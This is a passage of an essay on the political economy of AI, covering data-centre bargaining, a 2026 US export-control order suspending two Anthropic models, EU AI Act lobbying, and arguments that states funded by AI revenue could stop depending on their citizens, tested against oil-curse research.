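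In practice the owner would keep some bargaining power, because it can move or sell the chips, which make up much of the cost. The chips go out of date within a few years, and the county then needs the company to invest again. Other companies will also have noticed how the county treated the first one. The owner of a data centre therefore loses bargaining power more slowly than the owner of a mine does, and may regain some whenever the equipment needs replacing.

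Hosts can also be locked into their investments. A utility that builds power lines for a data centre can't easily get its money back, and households may have to cover the cost if the centre uses less power than planned. Marciniak (2026) reports in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that Ohio has introduced special tariffs that shift more of this risk to large users, and that Ireland has adopted new rules for connecting data centres to its grid. He also notes that a few very large customers can influence how a region plans its grid while remaining free to go elsewhere. It therefore makes sense for the host to settle who pays for the lines before building them.

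In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) suggest that a state could also restrain AI companies by threatening to cut them off from the power grid. They expect data centres worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than double the current amount, so a cutoff would certainly hurt the companies. But many data centres also run services for hospitals, banks and public agencies, and few governments would carry out a threat that shut down those services too.

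### The export-control order of June 2026

The American government used a more precise method to stop Anthropic, sending it a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains.

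Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It complied with the directive but argued that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns.

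This is hard to reconcile with the theory that officials protect business confidence. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) notes that Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion and, like other large AI startups, was preparing to sell shares to the public. The industry had also invested in good relations with the administration. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies that had bet heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach and now faced a vetting system.

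Anthropic had a poor outside option, and earning a large share of its revenue abroad would not have improved it much. HSBC could refuse the British government in 2008 because Britain could not stop its income from Asia. The American order, by contrast, targeted Anthropic's foreign customers. Revenue gives an exporter of controlled technology leverage only if its home government cannot block it, and Anthropic had no such revenue from these two models. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its offices in San Francisco, and if it had tried to move abroad, the government could have treated the transfer of the models as another export.

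Anthropic could have afforded to wait, since its October prospectus showed $131 billion on hand. Cash helps a company survive a dispute with a government, but to win, the company also has to withhold something the government needs. Anthropic could not gain leverage by withholding its models, because the government had just told it to do that.

Customers could turn to other AI companies in the meantime. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each part of the industry is by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. Use of the leading AI models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine firms of equal size, and cloud computing scores 1,410. Advanced chip packaging, a late step in making AI chips, scores 8,100. A government can do without one developer's newest models for a few weeks much more easily than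 it can do without the main supplier of packaging.

The order followed a dispute in February, when Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred federal agencies from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered the agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to R Street, a free-market think tank, the Pentagon had never before applied that label to an American company. McNaugher's defence contractors could hardly have refused, because many of them had no other customer. Anthropic could do without federal contracts because it had plenty of commercial customers, but it needed permission to serve them, and in June the government used its control over that permission instead.

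### Whether national security works like war

In June 2026 the American government still relied on private investors to pay for the data centres, and nothing prevented them from losing confidence and withholding their money. Block thought the business veto was weaker in wars when governments controlled capital flows and kept factories busy with military orders, but the American government was doing neither.

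National security gave officials a legal tool, export-control law, that they could use within a day and without asking Congress. The law may not have suited this purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls applying it this way unprecedented, because the order covered the mere use of a model, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review also raises doubts about whether the law fits. But a court challenge takes time, and a company with hundreds of millions of users may prefer to negotiate. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that officials had vetted.

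An executive order in June had ruled out compulsory licensing. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for advanced models that was "voluntary" in name only, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration did not publish the framework, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could share those models with other governments. Such secrecy makes it hard for investors to judge what the rules will cost them, so it could damage business confidence more than a strict law would.

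Fear of China can also lead officials either to restrict AI companies or to avoid restricting them. It is a reason to keep powerful models away from foreigners, but Stratfor warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A government that wants to win a race with China needs the companies to keep building. This strengthens their bargaining position on taxes, power supply and planning permission, but weakens their control over when they release a model.

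Gregory Allen, a former adviser on AI at a Washington think tank, complained to the Financial Times that the government was making policy through letters to single companies instead of rules for all. But a letter let the government single out Anthropic, much as regulators had singled out individual banks in 2008, so the Commerce Department could stop two models without frightening every AI investor at once. The department lifted the order after 18 days, so it is unclear whether it would have kept the order in place if investment had started to fall.

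### National champions and the AI Act

European governments had fewer AI companies than the United States and were more anxious to keep them. In November 2023, EU negotiators were close to finishing the AI Act, the union's main law on AI. France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie other products. They proposed codes of conduct for developers instead, at first without penalties.

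Each of the two larger countries had a national champion, a company that a government favours because it expects the company to secure national wealth or strength. France had Mistral, which former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded in Paris that spring. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that had just announced a funding round of about $500 million with backers including Bosch and SAP.

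Lobbying played a part, and it was a clear case of instrumental power. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until the previous year and argued publicly that the draft law threatened European AI companies. He knew the officials and the subject, and he owned shares in the company.

Still, ministers had their own reasons to listen. Mistral was only a few months old, and France would have lost very few jobs and almost no tax revenue if it had left. The government feared losing a future industry, and with it the chance to avoid depending on American suppliers. After the negotiators reached a deal in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. Italy also objected, though it had no company of similar standing, which suggests that the fear extended beyond two firms and their lobbyists.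 The lobbyists probably mattered most in persuading ministers that this particular part of the law was the dangerous one. That would fit Hacker and Pierson's expectation that lobbying shapes the details.

The three governments won only part of what they wanted. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers of openly released models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless the models pose systemic risk. The codes of conduct remained in the form of a code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply with the law.

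In February 2024, two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. This embarrassed politicians who had defended the company as a European alternative to American companies. Aleph Alpha later shifted from building its own large models towards helping companies and public agencies use AI. A government that relaxes a law to help a national champion cannot be sure that the company will stay independent or in the same business.

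In July 2025, a month before the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply, Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause in important parts of the act. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal would delay the rules for most of these uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The main reason the Commission gave was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

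That explanation is plausible because the standards were late, but companies had also been lobbying for a delay, and European leaders were worried about competitiveness. The proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in force, even though France and Germany had resisted these rules to protect their leading AI companies. This suggests that protecting Mistral was not the Commission's main aim. Manufacturers and other businesses that use AI had more to gain from the delay.

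Europe has a stronger position further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives that market the maximum score of 10,000 on Akimitsu's scale. In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. Nine months later, the American order cut European customers off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight. European governments had no say in the order, which gave them a stronger reason to want their own supplier than any lobbyist had offered in 2023.

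## States that live on AI revenue instead of their citizens' work

Governments need their citizens as well as their companies. Citizens do most of the work that governments tax, and they staff the army, the police and the tax office. Block thought officials look after business because they need revenue and fear losing votes. Those are also reasons to look after ordinary citizens.

This dependence may help explain why rulers gave ordinary people the vote. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when rulers needed large armies and offered political rights in return for service. Rulers also had to raise taxes to pay for the wars, and taxpayers demanded the vote in exchange. As industry grew, employers needed educated workers, although a single factory owner gained little from schools whose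 benefits took decades to appear. Von Knebel found less support for the idea that rulers extended the vote because they feared armed citizens, since there is little correlation between gun ownership and democracy.

People can keep a right after the reason for granting it is gone. When the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, the men who no longer had to serve kept the vote. But the government still relies on citizens to serve in its army and pay taxes.

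### Revenue, votes and the power to disobey

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines what would happen if a state no longer needed its citizens. It starts from the premise that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Elections are the most visible reason states serve their citizens, but even a dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police.

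Kulveit and colleagues' next premise is that AI could replace what citizens provide. AI companies could supply the revenue, automated weapons and surveillance could do the work of soldiers and police, and AI systems could draft laws and decide court cases. Governments would have reasons to let this happen even if nobody planned it. A state that kept people in these jobs might fall behind a rival that automated them. Automated officials would also be cheaper and, as long as they stayed under control, would not take bribes or build their own following. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a state would have less reason to serve its citizens and less to lose by restricting their liberties.

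In this argument, citizens lose their economic leverage, their votes and their power to disobey, but these losses could happen at different times. Citizens lose economic leverage when a strike or a tax revolt no longer harms the government much. They can still have influence after that. Pensioners can't go on strike and pay little payroll tax, yet governments are wary of cutting pensions because pensioners vote. The argument therefore also depends on votes counting for less.

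Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says, and voters would struggle to follow or challenge the results. This reliance on AI has little to do with where the government gets its money. It could happen in a country still funded by income tax, and a country funded by AI revenue could require its legislators to write their own laws.

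The power to disobey matters most when a government ignores an election. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to carry out an order. An automated force might never refuse, and better surveillance could let the government stop protests before they grew. Losing the power to disobey would be the hardest loss to reverse. People who lose their economic leverage can still vote for a different tax system, and if the government ignores their votes, they can still hope the army will side with them. Neither votes nor a sympathetic army helps against a government that controls automated police.

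### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. They compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and so depends little on taxing its citizens. In most rich countries, good schools and courts make people more productive, which raises tax revenue. An oil state gets its money from the wells, so it gains little from educating people who don't work on them. Economists call the poor results in such states the resource curse.

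Drago and Laine think advanced AI would be more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital, a few organisations control it, and it could produce income without most people's work. They expect it to affect governments more strongly than oil does. Oil states still need people to run the wells and ports, and because oil eventually runs out, a country such as Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries. If an AI system could do every job and kept improving, governments would have neither reason to invest in their people.

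Their bleakest example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion in the ground, but almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. They also cite work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's welfare spending to a credible threat of revolt.

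Drago and Laine admit Norway as the main exception. It has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 per person, and it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. They also accept diversification as a way out, but not Oman's approach of buying off a rebellious population, because the ruler can return to repression later and AI surveillance would make rebellion harder.

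*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching how much of a government's revenue comes from companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third of Congo's. The share alone is a poor warning sign, though, because Norway and Congo have nearly the same share and are governed very differently. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions made the difference.

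Drago and Laine propose remedies under the headings "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize". They want governments to fund defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralise AI. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later AI agents that earn money for individual users, who would pay tax on it. They also want governments to reform campaign finance, speed up the courts and ban AI systems from owning assets. If many people lost their economic role anyway, Drago and Laine suggest that a public fund could hold shares in automated companies and pay citizens a fixed part of the returns.

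The plan for worker tools follows most directly from their diagnosis, because it would keep the government dependent on working taxpayers. But they expect it to last only until AI can do nearly everything better than people. After that, they rely largely on ownership and democratic institutions, which, by their own argument, would be weakened by citizens' loss of economic leverage.

### Who could withhold the money

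The American government is still a long way from living on AI revenue. In the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes brought in $2.83 trillion of its $3.32 trillion in revenue, or 85%, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026*. Some of this was tax on investments, but $2.23 trillion was withheld, mostly from people's pay.

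The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that corporate income tax revenue fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of the fiscal year. That leaves about $270 billion, less than 7% of total revenue, during an investment boom. One likely reason is a 2025 law that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. As in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, the government gives up revenue when companies invest and collects it when the investments pay off. AI companies could therefore become very large before they pay much tax on their profits.

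Suppose that AI does most of the work and that three AI companies each provide 20% of federal revenue. Income and payroll taxes on everyone else provide 25%, and other sources provide the remaining 15%.

| | 2026, approximate | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Share from income and payroll taxes | 85% | 25% |
| Share from company profits | 7% | 60%, from three AI companies |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of income and payroll taxes stop | 8.5% | 2.5% |
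| Revenue lost if one AI company stops paying | Far less than 7% | 20% |

In the hypothetical case, the government could withstand a tax strike by a tenth of the population, but losing one company would cause a fiscal crisis. Labor strikes would also do little damage, because AI would keep producing. Soldiers could still refuse orders, and voters could still remove the government, unless those powers had also weakened.

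If the companies control the AI income, they have a more concentrated version of the veto that Block described. The investors he described were scattered and reacted separately, whereas three chief executives could easily agree on terms among themselves. The government would also find it harder to use the power it used against Anthropic in June 2026, since switching off a company's models would reduce the government's own revenue.

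A company's threat to stop paying would still be credible only if it had a workable alternative. A company whose data centres, staff and export permissions were all in the United States could not easily take its income elsewhere, and closing down would ruin its owners before it ruined the government. The company and the government would depend on each other, and citizens could influence the bargain only through their votes.

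Alternatively, the state could capture the income by taking over the companies or taxing away most of their profits. Their managers would then be much like the managers of a national oil company, with little of their own to withhold. The government would not depend on the companies or its citizens for money, though it would still need chips, electricity and customers. Some suppliers, like ASML in the Netherlands, would be abroad and could refuse to sell.

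Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become "the new rentiers" and governments to live on taxing them. This doesn't settle whether the companies or the governments would have more leverage. Most countries have no leading AI company, so they could lose income tax as jobs disappeared while the profits went to companies that paid tax in the United States or China.

### Oil income and democracy

Oil offers a partial test because it has passed from company control to state control. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil were more likely to be authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found a similar effect for other minerals but not for other commodities.

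Ross tested three explanations and found at least some evidence for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil may not bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organise. All three have a counterpart in the AI scenario, although Kulveit and colleagues go further on security forces, imagining ones that need hardly any people.

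Oil-rich countries may, however, be undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to control for this by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no resource curse in statistical tests covering 163 countries.

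Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*. Using the same data, they argued that most of those two centuries could not reveal the effect, because governments were not yet living on oil revenue. As late as 1949, only four countries produced significant amounts of oil. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies controlled most of the trade and took much of the profit. Governments then renegotiated the contracts or nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

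Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at nearly the same rate, about 1.7% a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 3.7% for countries without oil and 1.6% for oil producers. Many oil states did become more democratic in those years, so oil looked harmless when they were compared only with their own past and not with other countries, which changed faster.

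The difference persisted when Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's models and let the effect of oil change around 1980, but its size depended on the year they chose. In one model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by nearly five if it came in 1984. Their data on nationalisation were not good enough to prove that it was the cause. The timing also overlaps with the fall of communism, which brought democracy to many countries for reasons unrelated to oil, although their models control for the spread of democracy within regions and worldwide.

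Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross considered the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, but no longer made the same claim for other minerals. This weakens Congo as an example, since its wealth is mostly in metals.

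If Andersen and Ross are right, AI income endangers citizens more when the state captures it than when private companies keep it. But the companies that held the oil profits before the 1970s were mostly foreign and wanted little from the host country beyond its oil. AI companies that kept their income at home could use it to influence elections and laws, so the period before the 1970s does not show that leaving AI income with companies would be safe.

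The oil evidence is also mainly about dictatorships that fail to become democratic. Andersen and Ross note that other studies found no average effect of oil on countries that were already democracies, so Norway is less exceptional than Drago and Laine suggest. But an average can hide bad cases, such as Venezuela, which was a democracy for four decades before it became authoritarian while dependent on oil revenue. Even the richest oil states have needed human soldiers, so their history can't show what happens when a government no longer needs them.

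### Whether people would keep their votes, shares and jobs

The record of oil-producing democracies supports the objection that elections and courts would survive a change in who pays the taxes. Drago and Laine accept that institutions have a lot of inertia but expect incentives to overcome it in the long run. They cite research on the ancient world, where scarce bronze weapons favoured a small warrior elite and cheaper iron later allowed mass armies, after which power and wealth became less concentrated. They also argue that countries have to compete, so one that spends heavily on people it does not need may lose to one that spends less. However, these pressures could take generations to change institutions, which would give voters many chances to respond.

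Voters might also slow down AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans steadily lose power. Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that a country that holds back may become poorer and weaker than its rivals. That risk will probably put pressure on governments, but they may not give in to it. When American voters rejected nearly all the data centres on their ballots in November 2026, they used political power to make up for having little economic leverage over the companies.

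The LessWrong reader made a different objection, that the scenario assumes AI will become able to do every job but stop improving before it becomes dangerous in its own right. Drago and Laine do not rule out a faster and more dangerous course, but they expect slower progress, with several competing AI developers. If they are wrong, who controls the AI may matter more than the source of a state's tax revenue.

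Broad ownership could protect people's incomes if they lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might stay rich through shares or public payments, but doubt that this would preserve people's influence. They mention an argument that English landowners lost power to industrialists even though they began the industrial revolution with most of the capital. Small shareholders also have little to withhold, because selling shares only passes them to someone else, while a worker who leaves deprives the company of her labour. Large groups of shareholders could do more if they voted together.

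Public payments could even reverse the state's dependence on its citizens, because a government that pays most people's living costs can threaten to stop. A legal right to the payments would make such threats harder, as long as the courts could enforce it against the government.

People may also keep paid work because others prefer to deal with a person. Drago and Laine discuss teachers, whom most parents would probably still want for their children, but they argue that a state that didn't need educated workers would have no incentive to fund schools. This holds only if votes have already stopped mattering. Otherwise, a government that wanted parents' votes would have a reason to fund schools even if the pupils never paid tax.

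Most income from work has not disappeared so far. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% also counts the labour of self-employed people, so the difference does not mean that workers lost ten percentage points in two years. The low share fits their prediction, although a fall of this size could have other causes.

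Tax revenue has changed even less. According to CBO, income and payroll taxes brought in 5% more in the first seven months of fiscal 2026 than a year earlier. Their share of federal revenue slipped from 87% to 85%, probably because of higher tariffs, since companies paid less tax on their profits.
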